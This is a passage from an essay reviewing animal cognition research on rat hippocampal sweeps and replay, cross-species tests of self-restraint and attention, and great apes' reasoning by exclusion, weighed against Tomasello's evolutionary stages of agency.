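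Nakano and colleagues then reanalysed recordings that Vollan's group had made from a rat on an M-shaped maze. The sweeps alternated at the fork, but they also alternated on the way back, when the correct turn was always the same, and at most of the outer corners, where the rat could go only one way. If alternation were a sign of weighing two options, it should be weaker where there is only one. Matching activity in and beside the entorhinal cortex also came about 35 milliseconds earlier than in the hippocampus. These results come from a single rat, as Nakano and colleagues acknowledge, and need repeating, but they are still a serious problem for the strongest reading of the 2020 result. They are less of a problem for Johnson and Redish, whose sweeps appeared during pauses and covered one arm before the other, although their decoder had the same limitation.

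### What replay is about

When a rat rests, its hippocampus produces another kind of sequence, called replay. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes it as place cells spontaneously firing in sequences that match past trajectories. Some replay runs backwards, and some follows paths the rat has never taken, which might suggest that the rat is mentally trying out a route.

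Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*. They moved the reward in an eight-armed maze from time to time, so rats had to remember where it had been. The rats also had an opportunity for replay before each choice. The replayed arms did not match the arm the rat chose next. Replay favoured arms that had held a reward earlier and arms the rat had not visited for a while, which suggests that it helps keep memories from fading. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports very little replay at the choice point, where planning would be useful, in four rats that had to avoid shocks. Nearly all of it happened at the reward sites between trials.

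Evidence from people gives more support to the idea that replay is used for planning. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that replay of possible paths before a choice increased when planning was more useful. After the outcome, replay favoured paths that people had visited less in the recent past, much as in Gillespie's rats. Replay may therefore support planning and preserve memories at different times, but a result in humans can't show that rats use it to plan.

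### Sweeps towards a remembered goal

The best reply to the look-around account uses a task in which the rat's goal, movement and head can each lie in a different direction. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed recordings from five rats on a maze of platforms that go up and down. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal. Across 137,651 sweeps, the direction of the sweep matched the direction of the goal more closely than that of the rat's movement or head. When the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps pointed more towards the new location than the old one.

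So sweeps do more than alternate between left and right. According to Nakano and colleagues, newer recordings by Vollan's group also show sweeps shifting towards food or towards the direction of movement. A model by Yu and colleagues could reconcile the findings. Its sweeps alternate between left and right when it has no goal, and turn towards the goal when a signal for the goal's direction is added. Vollan and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that training might align sweeps with paths to goals.

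Yu and colleagues also found that sweeps pointed more consistently at the goal in the last five seconds before a correct choice than before a wrong one, even after they allowed for distance. They call the sweeps a basis for planning. With five rats the difference is modest (p = 0.03 on a one-sided test), and alertness could improve both the sweeps and the choice. During those five seconds the rat does not yet know which two platforms will rise, so it can't be comparing them. The sweeps seem to provide the direction of the goal. Once the platforms are up, the rat only has to take the one closer to that direction, which it can do without imagining itself on either.

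This is better evidence for a represented goal than any of the lizard experiments provide, but representing a goal does not amount to the either/or comparison that Tomasello requires of an intentional agent.

### Interfering with the signal

Recordings can show that sweeps accompany good choices. To find out whether rats use the sweeps to choose, researchers have to alter them and see whether the choices change.

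Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, came closest. While rats were running, the researchers used light to activate cells in the medial septum, which helps to pace the theta rhythm. This scrambled the order in which place cells fired within each theta cycle but left the cells' preferred places and later replay intact. In a new W-shaped maze, four treated rats learned less well than eight controls, but only on the harder part of the task, in which the correct arm depends on the one visited before. Precise timing within the theta cycle therefore matters for learning. But the rats may have chosen badly because they had stored the earlier visits badly, rather than because they couldn't compare the arms.

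Two earlier experiments favour that interpretation. In a 2021 study cited by Nakano and colleagues, Quirk and colleagues disturbed the septum and impaired performance only when they did so on the way back from the reward. Disturbing it on the central arm, just before the choice, had no effect, and Zhang and colleagues found the same with a different form of stimulation. If animals chose by means of sweeps on the way to the fork, disturbance there should have impaired performance. Perhaps it didn't because animals that know a maze well no longer need to deliberate, as the fading of vicarious trial and error would suggest. Disturbing the septum during early learning, and only on passes with a lot of head-turning, would be a fairer test.

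Brain activity before a run does seem to matter in some cases. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, researchers silenced part of the hippocampus while rats sat in a start box. Rats trained to find food by its place in the room then chose less accurately, while rats trained to find it relative to their own bodies were unaffected. The first group evidently needed the hippocampus before setting out. But silencing it removes both recall of the food's location and any simulation of the routes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rats were comparing several places or just remembering one.

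Rats represent places they are not in, including a remembered goal and probably the paths ahead of them, so they do far more than react to what they can see and smell. This is much of what Tomasello needs to show that rats simulate actions. But nobody has yet shown that a rat compares the values of the simulated options and acts on the result. To show that, an experimenter would have to block sweeps towards one arm but not the other and find that the rat's choices shifted.

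Nakano and colleagues propose an easier experiment, using a maze shaped like an F, with both choice arms on the same side of the stem. Sweeps that always alternated between left and right would point toward the arms on one cycle and toward no arm on the next. If the sweeps alternated between the two arms, the task must be shaping them. If they didn't, and rats learned the F-maze as easily as the T-maze, it would be hard to argue that rats need alternating sweeps to choose.

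## Do attention and self-restraint set mammals apart?

An animal that chooses between two options has to hold itself back from the one it rejects. If early mammals had an executive tier and early vertebrates lacked one, living mammals should be better than lizards at restraining themselves. Researchers can test this without recording from the brain, so they have tested dozens of species, and the results don't fit the theory neatly.

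Psychologists count self-restraint as part of executive function, the abilities an animal uses to control its thinking and behaviour. Tomasello adopts a common division of executive function into three parts. Inhibition means holding back a strong but wrong response, or ignoring a distraction. Working memory means keeping information in mind and using it. Cognitive flexibility means switching to another rule or method when the current one stops working. If Tomasello is right about the squirrel on its branch, it would use all three. It would need working memory to keep both routes in mind, inhibition to avoid leaping at the nut while it considers the trunk, and flexibility to change its plan if the jump turned out to be too long. An animal limited to go/no-go decisions could manage with much less, since it only has to halt.

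The squirrel on the branch is an observation. In the few experiments on squirrels, they have done better on flexibility than on inhibition. On flexibility, Tomasello cites *Behavioral flexibility*, a review by Stephen Lea, Pizza Ka Yee Chow and colleagues. In *Serial reversal learning in gray squirrels* (2015), Chow and colleagues gave five squirrels four food wells, with rewards in one diagonal pair. Each time the squirrels learned which pair held the rewards, the experimenters moved the rewards to the other pair. The squirrels made fewer errors as the reversals went on. The simple learning rule that could explain the colour reversals of Leal and Powell's anoles does not predict this improvement, because an animal following it would take as long to reverse the fifth time as the first.

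### Two tests of restraint

In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) used two tests that almost any animal can take. In one, the A-not-B task, the experimenter sets three containers in a row and hides food in one at the end, A, while the animal watches. The animal has to find the food there three times running. On the test trial, the experimenter hides the food in A again, then moves it in full view to the container at the other end, B, and lets the animal search. The animal passes only if it goes to B first. Each animal gets one test trial, and a species' score is the percentage of animals that pass.

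The cylinder task starts with food in the middle of an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The animal learns to go round to one of the openings. Once it has done so in four out of five consecutive trials, the experimenter replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food straight ahead through the wall, but has to go round to an opening without first bumping into the wall. Its score is the percentage of ten trials it gets right.

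In both tests the animal must resist a tempting response and make the correct one. The A-not-B task requires it to stop doing what it has just learned, whereas the cylinder task requires it to keep doing what it has just learned even though it can see the food. An animal that simply repeated its last successful movement would fail the first test and pass the second.

### Thirty-six species

MacLean's group tested 567 animals from 36 species, of which 29 were mammals (23 of them primates) and seven were birds. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score. Brain volume relative to body size predicted little across the whole sample, though it was a somewhat better predictor among primates. Primates with more varied diets also scored higher, but social group size made no difference. MacLean's group suggests that larger brains have more neurons and more room for specialised networks,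 and that a varied diet may have favoured the flexibility to try new foods. The Asian elephant, which had the largest brain in the sample, scored lowest on the A-not-B task.

Mikel Delgado and Lucia Jacobs contributed the squirrel data. In *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a University of California, Berkeley press release, Delgado reports that squirrels and gerbils tended to return to the cup where they had learned to find food. Squirrels, which Tomasello uses to represent early mammals, therefore tended to fail a standard test of inhibition.

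*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the A-not-B scores and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. Lemurs and their relatives, rodents and birds did not. If the task detected an executive tier, that tier would have arisen within the primates, long after the first mammals. But the samples are too small to show that the other groups lack the ability. The comparison includes only three bird species and apparently one rodent, and each animal had a single trial. The chance level is also unclear. A random choice among three containers is right a third of the time, but an animal that ignores the middle one, which never held food, would be right half the time by guessing.

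### Crows, guppies and lizards

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with three species from the crow family. Five ravens made no mistakes in a combined 50 trials, matching the score of chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large. Jackdaws scored higher than bonobos and gorillas. Absolute brain size did predict scores among the birds, so it may be a useful predictor within a class of animals but not across classes. A later reanalysis by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the corresponding part of a bird's brain, predicts scores better than brain volume does.

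The number of neurons is unlikely to explain how guppies perform on tests of self-restraint. Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and Bisazza (2017), in *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*, trained ten guppies to swim into a tube four centimetres long. The guppies went straight to an opening on 53 per cent of their first ten trials with the transparent tube. The average for the mammals and birds in MacLean's sample was 63 per cent, or 58 per cent without the apes. A guppy's brain is less than a hundredth the size of the smallest brain in that sample.

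Lizards did worse. Santacà and colleagues gave bearded dragons and Hermann's tortoises the same procedure, and both scored near the bottom of the range for vertebrates. The biologist Birgit Szabo and her colleagues had already tested five species of skink, but with a wire-mesh tube. Even so, *Context specific response inhibition*, their study of the eastern water skink, reports that the species did as well as brown lemurs, marmosets and some parrots.

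| Animal | Correct trials | Conditions that affect the comparison | Score listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | Reaches in by hand | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Raven | 100% | Five birds, all used to transparent surfaces | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Jackdaw | 97% | Ten birds, all used to transparent surfaces | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Coyote | 95% | Reaches in with its mouth | Kabadayi and colleagues |
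| New Caledonian crow | 92% | Ten birds, all used to transparent surfaces | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | Reaches in by hand | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Domestic dog | 79% | Reaches in with its mouth | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | Reaches in with its beak | Kabadayi and colleagues |
| Guppy | 53% | Swims in; needed about 17 training trials | Lucon-Xiccato and colleagues |
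| Small mammals and small songbirds | 25–40% | Several species together | Santacà and colleagues |
| Five species of skink | 26–45% | Wire mesh instead of clear plastic | Santacà and colleagues |
| Bearded dragon | 31% | Eight animals; walks in with its whole body | Santacà and colleagues |
| Hermann's tortoise | 22% | 24 animals; walks in with its whole body | Santacà and colleagues |

All the scores except the skinks' come from the first ten trials with a transparent tube. With so few animals, differences of a few points mean little, and the ten guppies varied widely among themselves. The skinks' scores are not strictly comparable with the rest because their barrier was mesh, which is easier to see than clear plastic. Researchers comparing the two kinds of barrier have found that the effect of using one or the other depends on the species. The overlap between small mammals and reptiles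 matters more for Tomasello's account than the gap between chimpanzees and tortoises.

### Do the tests measure one ability?

An animal may bump into clear plastic because it can't restrain itself, or because it doesn't know that the plastic is solid. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of MacLean's seven bird species improved significantly over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the tube. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had encountered transparent objects from a young age. But experience doesn't explain everything. Santacà and colleagues cite an experiment in which guppies that had grown up with transparent obstacles did no better than guppies that hadn't. In *Blue tits are outperformed by great tits*, experience did not improve the blue tits' scores either.

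Body form and apparatus also affect scores. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that cats scored as well as apes and crows on large cylinders but worse on smaller ones, though a cat's self-control presumably doesn't depend on the size of the cylinder. Tortoises tend to push through vegetation, so one that walks into a transparent wall may be using a method that normally works. Hunger can also lower scores, because it is harder for an animal to turn away from food it wants more, and nobody knows how to equalize hunger across species as different as tortoises and crows.

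Another problem, according to *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, is that animals learn a route during the opaque training phase. An animal that had learned it thoroughly could pass the transparent test out of habit, which is almost the opposite of the self-restraint researchers want to measure.

The A-not-B task tests more than self-restraint, because the animal has to follow a human hand and remember where the food went, as well as resist searching the old location. New Caledonian crows did better at it after training in following hand movements, which suggests that some untrained crows had failed because they weren't attending to the hand. Kabadayi and colleagues also object to counting a search in the middle container as a failure of inhibition, since the animal never had a habit of looking there.

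If both tests measured inhibition, species that did well on one should do well on the other. Across the 23 species that took both, the correlation was about 0.5, so scores on one test account for only about a quarter of the variation on the other. That correlation is respectable for such different tasks, but it is based on species averages and doesn't show that the same individuals do well on both. In Szabo's water skinks, the lizards that learned the first stage of a choice task tended to do worse at the detour. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests often lack both validity (measuring what they are meant to measure) and reliability (giving consistent results). Their review leaves open whether inhibition is one ability or several.

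According to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a better one later, yet some do no better than water skinks on the cylinder. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, criticised MacLean's group for drawing conclusions about self-control from tests of a simpler kind of inhibition. An animal that grabs at food through plastic gets nothing, so it has no smaller reward to give up. Tomasello's either/or decision involves rejecting something the animal could have, which makes waiting for a better reward the more relevant test. Cuttlefish can pass that test, so it doesn't set mammals apart either.

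MacLean's group anticipated some of these objections. Every species met the same standard before its test, and the number of practice trials it needed did not predict its score, so slow learners weren't at an obvious disadvantage. This can't rule out the problem with clear plastic, because the animals practised on an opaque tube. Two other findings support the tests more strongly. Different laboratories got similar scores when they tested separate populations of the same species, and the primates with high scores are also the ones that field researchers more often report using tools, inventing new behaviour and deceiving one another. Artefacts of the apparatus alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The tests seem to measure something real about a primate's control of its behaviour, but it's much less clear that they measure the same thing in a tortoise.

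### Attention

Tomasello counts ignoring distractions as part of inhibition in his division of executive function, but an animal can hold its body still while its attention goes to whatever moves. On his account, attention can't be new in mammals, since goal-directed agents already attend to situations that matter to their goals. A lizard that stops eating when it sees a python is attending to something important, but the snake has captured its attention. To show that an animal directs its own attention, an experimenter has to keep the scene the same and change only what the animal is looking for. If the animal then notices different things, the brightness or movement of the objects can't be the reason.

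Another method tests whether a subject can pursue a goal despite a distraction. The human version is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and are slower when the word names a different colour. In a version for chimpanzees, the animals had to choose a stimulus by its colour while the frame around it had the colour of the wrong answer. In another version, the distraction is an upsetting picture, such as one of a snake or the vet. Loyant and colleagues found that variants of the Stroop task made up less than 3 per cent of their sample, and that nearly all the work was on primates. This work therefore can't show that other animals lack this kind of control.

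Pigeons provide fairly good evidence of steered attention outside the mammals. In *Attentional priming and visual search in pigeons* (1989), the psychologist Patricia Blough had pigeons search for a target among distractors. They found it more efficiently when a cue had signaled in advance which target would appear. The cue made nothing in the display more conspicuous, so the birds must have improved because they were readier for one target than another. However, expecting a target is not quite the same as deciding to look for it.

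The evidence from fish is less direct. Shai Gabay and colleagues (2013) found in *Inhibition of return in the archer fish* that a flash on one side first helped and then hindered the fish's response to a target there, as it does in people. But the flash drew the fish's attention, so they did not need to direct it themselves. Comparable experiments on lizards are hard to find, so nobody can say whether a hunting lizard can keep its attention on a cricket when something brighter moves beside it.

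### Where would the boundary run?

These results don't support a boundary between mammals and other vertebrates. Species show large differences of degree on the cylinder task, but these don't follow the division into classes. Apes, crows and coyotes score highest, and some small mammals score lowest, along with the lizards.

Tomasello could reply that the bearded dragons' failure is informative. They entered the opaque tube on 98 per cent of trials, so they were willing and able to reach the food that way, but they failed most trials with the transparent tube. This is about as close to his requirement as any experiment on lizards gets. But the tubes differ in how visible the wall is as well as in how much restraint they require, and the dragons improved with practice, averaging 41 per cent correct over 20 trials. By the same argument, mammals that score as low as lizards would also lack an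 executive tier. Early mammals were small and had small brains, so these low-scoring mammals are probably a better guide to them than chimpanzees or coyotes are.

The crows' results fit Tomasello's account, since he already accepts that some birds evolved executive control separately. The guppies' results are harder for him to explain. Their ancestors and ours separated about 450 million years ago, and Santacà and colleagues suggest that a later duplication of the whole genome gave bony fish the raw material to evolve advanced abilities of their own. If so, this kind of restraint has evolved at least three times, in mammals, birds and bony fish. Alternatively, early vertebrates may already have had some of it, which would put part of the executive tier in Tomasello's first stage. He could also deny that the cylinder task requires an executive tier, but then the lizards' low scores would no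 longer count as evidence that they lack one.

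## Can great apes work out what they have not seen?

Tomasello draws his next boundary between great apes and other mammals. He classes great apes as rational agents, which check their own decisions, infer hidden causes and draw logically structured conclusions. Psychologists have tested for such inferences mostly by hiding food from apes and giving them clues to where it is.

### A cup that makes no noise

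Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, hid food in one of two opaque cups and tested bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. He either let them look into a cup or shook one, which rattled if it held the food. The apes chose the rattling cup, but this is weak evidence of inference, since many animals can learn to associate a noise with food.

The condition in which Call shook only the empty cup is more informative. Neither cup made a noise, so a learned link between rattling and food can't explain why the apes as a group still chose the cup he hadn't shaken. *Understanding of and reasoning about object–object relationships in long-tailed macaques?* describes two steps in this task. The animal has to infer from the silence that the shaken cup is empty, and then that the food is in the other one.

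Call concluded that the apes understood that the food caused the noise. His control tests did not support the alternative explanations that the apes disliked cups that moved silently, liked noisy cups in general, or learned gradually during the study.

Daniel Hanus and Call used weight instead of sound. The balance-beam experiment that Tomasello discusses comes from their paper *Chimpanzees infer the location of a reward on the basis of the effect of its weight* (2008). In a control, something other than the banana tilted the beam, and the chimpanzees did not prefer the lower cup. In *Chimpanzee problem-solving* (2011), Hanus and Call had chimpanzees look for the one bottle of juice among several opaque bottles. The chimpanzees did better when they could identify the full bottle by its greater weight than when they could identify it only by its colour.

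The inference about the beam runs from effect to cause. Food makes the beam tilt, the beam has tilted, so the food is at the lower end. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, discuss a similar case, in which chimpanzees used the trail left by a piece of food to find it. They point out that such reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's diagnosis, and is not logically valid, because something else could have produced the effect. These experiments therefore bear on whether apes can infer hidden causes, but the claim that apes reason logically needs other evidence.

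### Causes, or familiar patterns?

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli deny that any nonhuman animal reasons about hidden causes. They argue that animals learn and use relations they can perceive, but that only humans reinterpret these as instances of abstract relations such as force or support. On this view, a chimpanzee may know a lot about how full containers look, sound and feel without knowing why. Call's controls rule out learning only during the study, and apes in zoos handle objects every day, so they could have learned long before it that silent containers are empty. In *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006), Call found that older apes inferred better than younger ones, whatever their memory ability. Either experience or slow maturation would explain this.

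The main reply relies on the contrast between causal and arbitrary cues. In the bottle experiment, colour was as reliable a guide to the juice as weight, so an animal that merely learned which cues go with food should have found them equally easy. Penn and his co-authors can answer that chimpanzees have experienced weight going with full containers all their lives, but not colour. A comparison with dogs makes this answer less convincing. *Making inferences about the location of hidden food*, by Brauer, Kaminski and colleagues including Call and Tomasello, gave dogs, chimpanzees and bonobos the same tasks. The results supported the prediction that dogs would be especially good at using human gestures such as pointing, and apes at using causal cues such as the noise from a shaken cup. Pet dogs presumably hear food rattle in containers too, so merely hearing the noise isn't enough to explain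 the apes' success. However, apes also pick up containers and shake them, which dogs don't do.

The two sides disagree about how general an ape's knowledge is. A person who understands weight expects a heavy object to tilt a beam, dent a cushion and be hard to lift, all for the same reason. An ape might instead have a separate expectation about each. Povinelli argued for something like this in *World Without Weight* (2012). To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to teach apes about an object's weight in one setting and see whether they predicted its effects in an unfamiliar one. The beam and bottle experiments show that chimpanzees are good at picking up causal clues, but Penn and his colleagues ask for more than that.

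### Why two cups are not enough

The Stoic logician Chrysippus told of a dog that chases a rabbit to a point where the path splits into three. The dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog may be reasoning "A or B or C, not A, not B, therefore C", although Chrysippus decided that it was doing something simpler. Logicians call this pattern of reasoning the disjunctive syllogism, and animal psychologists call it inference or reasoning by exclusion.

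The two-cup task tests the same ability in apes. The experimenter hides food in cup A or B, then shows the ape that A is empty. According to *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, Grether and Maslow devised the task and Call later modified it. Chimpanzees find it easy, and the 16 that Engelmann and colleagues tested chose B on 95 per cent of trials. But an animal would also choose B if it merely avoided the cup it had just seen empty, or if it kept searching after finding nothing.

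Two other results count against this explanation. Engelmann and colleagues cite experiments in which chimpanzees watched an apple go into one cup and a banana into another. When the experimenter showed them one of the fruits outside its cup, they chose the other cup, although they had never seen an empty one. In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* (2022), Call hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier while a third cup stood untouched in the open. He then removed one of the two hidden cups. The apes preferred the other hidden cup to the third cup if the removed one was empty, but had no preference if it held the food, a difference that avoiding an empty cup can't produce.

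Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, described an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. An animal might think "maybe A" and "maybe B" without connecting the two. When A turns out to be empty, only "maybe B" is left, so the animal goes to B, though it is no more confident than before that the food is there. Mody and Carey found that 23-month-olds passed the two-cup task, but warned that the children could have passed it in this way.

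### What four cups add

Mody and Carey used two pairs of cups to separate these possibilities. The experimenter hides one reward in A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. B must therefore hold a reward, while C and D each have a 50 per cent chance of holding one. Someone who reasons by exclusion should choose B every time, whereas someone who treats B, C and D as three unrelated places a reward might be should choose B only a third of the time.

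A child might still choose B because the experimenter has just drawn attention to that pair. In *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?* (2021), Shalini Gautam, Thomas Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw therefore added trials in which the first cup, A, contains a reward, which the experimenter then discards. If A held the reward, B must be empty, so the right choice is C or D. A child drawn to the pair just handled will choose wrongly. Another task uses three cups, with one reward in a single cup and another in one of a pair.

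Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed another strategy, which would lead to different choices. In their view, young children and other animals make a single guess about where each reward is and treat it as a fact. Suppose an animal has guessed A and C. If it sees that A is empty, it changes its first guess to B. It now treats B and C as both containing food, so it picks between them at random and chooses B half the time. If A did hold food but the food is now gone, the animal's only remaining guess is C, in the other pair, so it should nearly always choose C.

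| Strategy | Three cups: takes the lone cup | Four cups, one shown empty: takes its partner | Four cups, food removed from one: moves to the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by exclusion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unconnected maybes, or just avoiding the cup already opened | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| One guess per reward, treated as fact | 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Choosing each cup in proportion to its chance of holding food | 50% | 50% | 100% |
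| Chimpanzees tested by Engelmann and colleagues | 51% | 48% | 85% |

In the fourth strategy, an animal spreads its choices in proportion to each option's chances. When A is empty, the chances for B, C and D are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the animal takes B on 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) of trials, which is half. Such an animal understands that A's contents bear on B's, but it doesn't put all its choices on the best option.

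### Children, baboons and a parrot

In Mody and Carey's study, three-year-olds chose the partner of the empty cup on 58 per cent of trials, four-year-olds on 64 per cent and five-year-olds on 76 per cent. Younger children didn't reliably prefer it. Children in Gautam and her co-authors' study scored higher, from 72 per cent at two and a half to 82 per cent at five. But when the first cup had held a reward, the youngest children in that study moved to the other pair on only 54 per cent of trials, less often than if they had guessed. Three-year-olds moved on 60 per cent, four-year-olds on 74 per cent and five-year-olds on 98 per cent. Young children can evidently work out that a cup must hold the reward when its partner is empty before they can work out that a cup must be empty when its partner held the reward.

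In *Reasoning through the disjunctive syllogism in monkeys* (2021), Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon gave olive baboons a version of the four-cup task closer to foraging, in which the baboon opened one cup itself and then chose again from the other three. According to Jones and Call's summary in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025), four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. After opening an empty cup, three of those four chose the other cup in its pair more often than chance, but after finding food, those three chose at random. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2021), in *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?*, objected that the baboons had therefore not understood that only one cup in a pair could hold food.

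The baboons' success after an empty cup may also be partly due to how the cups were laid out. Jones and Call calculate that an animal that opens a cup at random and then tries one next to it will change pairs on only a quarter of trials. This habit would make it look logical after an empty cup and illogical after a full one. The habit can't fully explain the results, because a baboon that followed it consistently would have done worse than chance after finding food.

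The best performance by an animal comes from Griffin, a Grey parrot. Pepperberg and colleagues (2019), in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot*, gave him the three-cup and four-cup tasks. He succeeded on both and did at least as well as five-year-old children. Griffin is a single bird with many years of training in English labels, so his success is weak evidence about untrained parrots or about reasoning without any language.

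### Apes and the 50 per cent problem

Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, and the table gives their scores. The chimpanzees took the cup in the target position on 48 per cent of trials when the four cups were arranged in two pairs, but on 29 per cent when the cups formed one group. The pairing therefore affected their choices, which rules out the explanations that they treated the cups as unconnected possibilities or habitually took the nearest one. On trials in which food had gone, the corresponding figures for changing pairs were 85 and 75 per cent, a smaller and only just significant difference.

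Forgetting doesn't easily explain why the apes fell short of 100 per cent. In a follow-up with eight chimpanzees, the experimenter moved the cups closer together and left the first cup open as a reminder. The chimpanzees again chose the cup paired with it on 48 per cent of trials. Engelmann and colleagues sided with Chrysippus, concluding that non-deductive strategies fit the results best.

It is harder to say which strategy chimpanzees use. The researchers suggest that they make single guesses, or have a cruder idea that there is "food here" and "food there", which predicts the same scores. They also consider whether chimpanzees update probabilities, but object that this doesn't predict a score near 50 per cent. It does if chimpanzees choose in proportion to the chances. Another experiment, in Hanus and Call's *When maths trumps logic* (2014), counts against all three explanations. Chimpanzees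 preferred a single baited cup to a set of six with food in one. An animal that treats its guess as fact should be indifferent between the two, and so should one that thinks only of "here" and "there". Proportional choice also predicts 50 per cent, because the chances of the six cups add up to one. Chimpanzees seem to have some graded sense of how likely each cup is to contain food, without treating certainty as special.

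Jones and Call tested 19 apes of four species at Twycross Zoo. When the experimenter opened the first cup, the apes moved to the other pair of cups on 60 per cent of trials if that cup was empty and 69 per cent if it held food. The difference is in the right direction but small, and the chimpanzees did not contribute to it. One five-year-old orangutan did much better when she opened the first cup herself, changing pairs on 8 per cent of trials after an empty cup and about 90 per cent after finding food.

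She could have got her scores by following a simple rule of moving to the other pair after a success and staying after a failure. Jones and Call therefore retested the more successful apes, adding trials in which both pieces of food were in the same pair, where the rule gives the wrong answer. The apes then stopped distinguishing between empty and full cups on the ordinary trials. The orangutan made some of the mistakes that the rule predicts, though random guessing would also explain them. Jones and Call suspect that the four-cup task makes heavy demands on memory and attention as well as on reasoning, which would make a low score as hard to interpret as one on the transparent cylinder.

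### Can an ape consider two possibilities at once?

If Leahy and Carey are right, an ape never thinks that food might be in either of two places. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) had already reported supporting evidence in *Children's and apes' preparatory responses to two mutually exclusive possibilities*. They dropped an item into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Anyone who realises that it could come out on either side should put a hand under each exit. Most four-year-olds did so, but two-year-olds and apes usually covered only one. The apes may have covered one exit because doing so takes less effort and still catches the item half the time.

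Engelmann and colleagues then looked for situations that gave chimpanzees a better reason to prepare for both outcomes. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which chimpanzees kept access to two containers while they searched for one piece of food, but only if they had not seen where it went. They may have been putting off a guess until they could look. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), a person tried to steal one of two pieces of food. Chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when they couldn't tell which one the person would go for. That is hard to explain if they had settled on one guess. They could still have seen a threat to each piece separately, without understanding that the person would try to steal only one.

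Jones and Call's own experiment is more direct, because it made chimpanzees bet on their guesses. They hid a whole grape under one of two cups and let the chimpanzee choose a cup. Before revealing what was under it, they offered half a grape in exchange. A chimpanzee that knows where the grape is should refuse, while one that is guessing has an even chance of a whole grape, which is worth half a grape on average. The nine chimpanzees took the half on about 11 per cent of trials when they had watched the hiding and 53 per cent when they hadn't. In a second experiment, the chimpanzees never saw the hiding, and they took the half less often when there was only one cup than when there were two. If they treated every guess as a fact, they should have behaved the same way in both cases.

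Jones and Call then showed the chimpanzee what was under the cup it had rejected. If that cup was empty, the chosen cup must hold the grape, and if it held the grape, the chosen cup must be empty. In the final version of the experiment, the chimpanzees took the half grape on about 13 per cent of trials when the rejected cup was empty and 71 per cent when it held the grape. The experimenters had put the half grape in a new position and mimed removing a grape from the empty cup, so the chimpanzees could not simply have been responding to where the experimenter's hands had been.

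This is the strongest evidence that apes connect the two possibilities. They used what they learned about one cup to re-evaluate the other, which an animal that treated the possibilities as unrelated would have no reason to do. Jones and Call admit that this still doesn't demonstrate deduction. A chimpanzee would keep the second cup whether it concluded that the grape must be there or only raised its estimate from 50 to 90 per cent. In one information-seeking task, chimpanzees that had ruled out two of three places usually still checked the third before choosing it, as if they were not quite certain.

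### Does the boundary belong at apes?

Many animals besides apes pass the two-cup task. *Inference by Exclusion in Goffin Cockatoos (Cacatua goffini)* lists reports of inference by exclusion in dogs, dolphins, sea lions, dwarf goats, sheep, parrots, members of the crow family and various primates. Several simpler strategies can also produce success with two cups, so the list doesn't show that goats reason like apes. But because so many species pass, Tomasello can't use the task to separate rational agents from intentional ones.

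Results from the four-cup task don't support putting the boundary there either. Engelmann and colleagues describe the baboons' performance as similar to their chimpanzees', and say that the two teams reached opposite conclusions largely because they compared the scores with different baselines. Ferrigno and colleagues used the 33 per cent expected from random choice among three cups, while Engelmann's team used the 50 per cent expected from single guesses. If baboons and apes reason by exclusion to a similar degree, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor that lived before there were any apes, which would move this part of Tomasello's third stage back to early monkeys.

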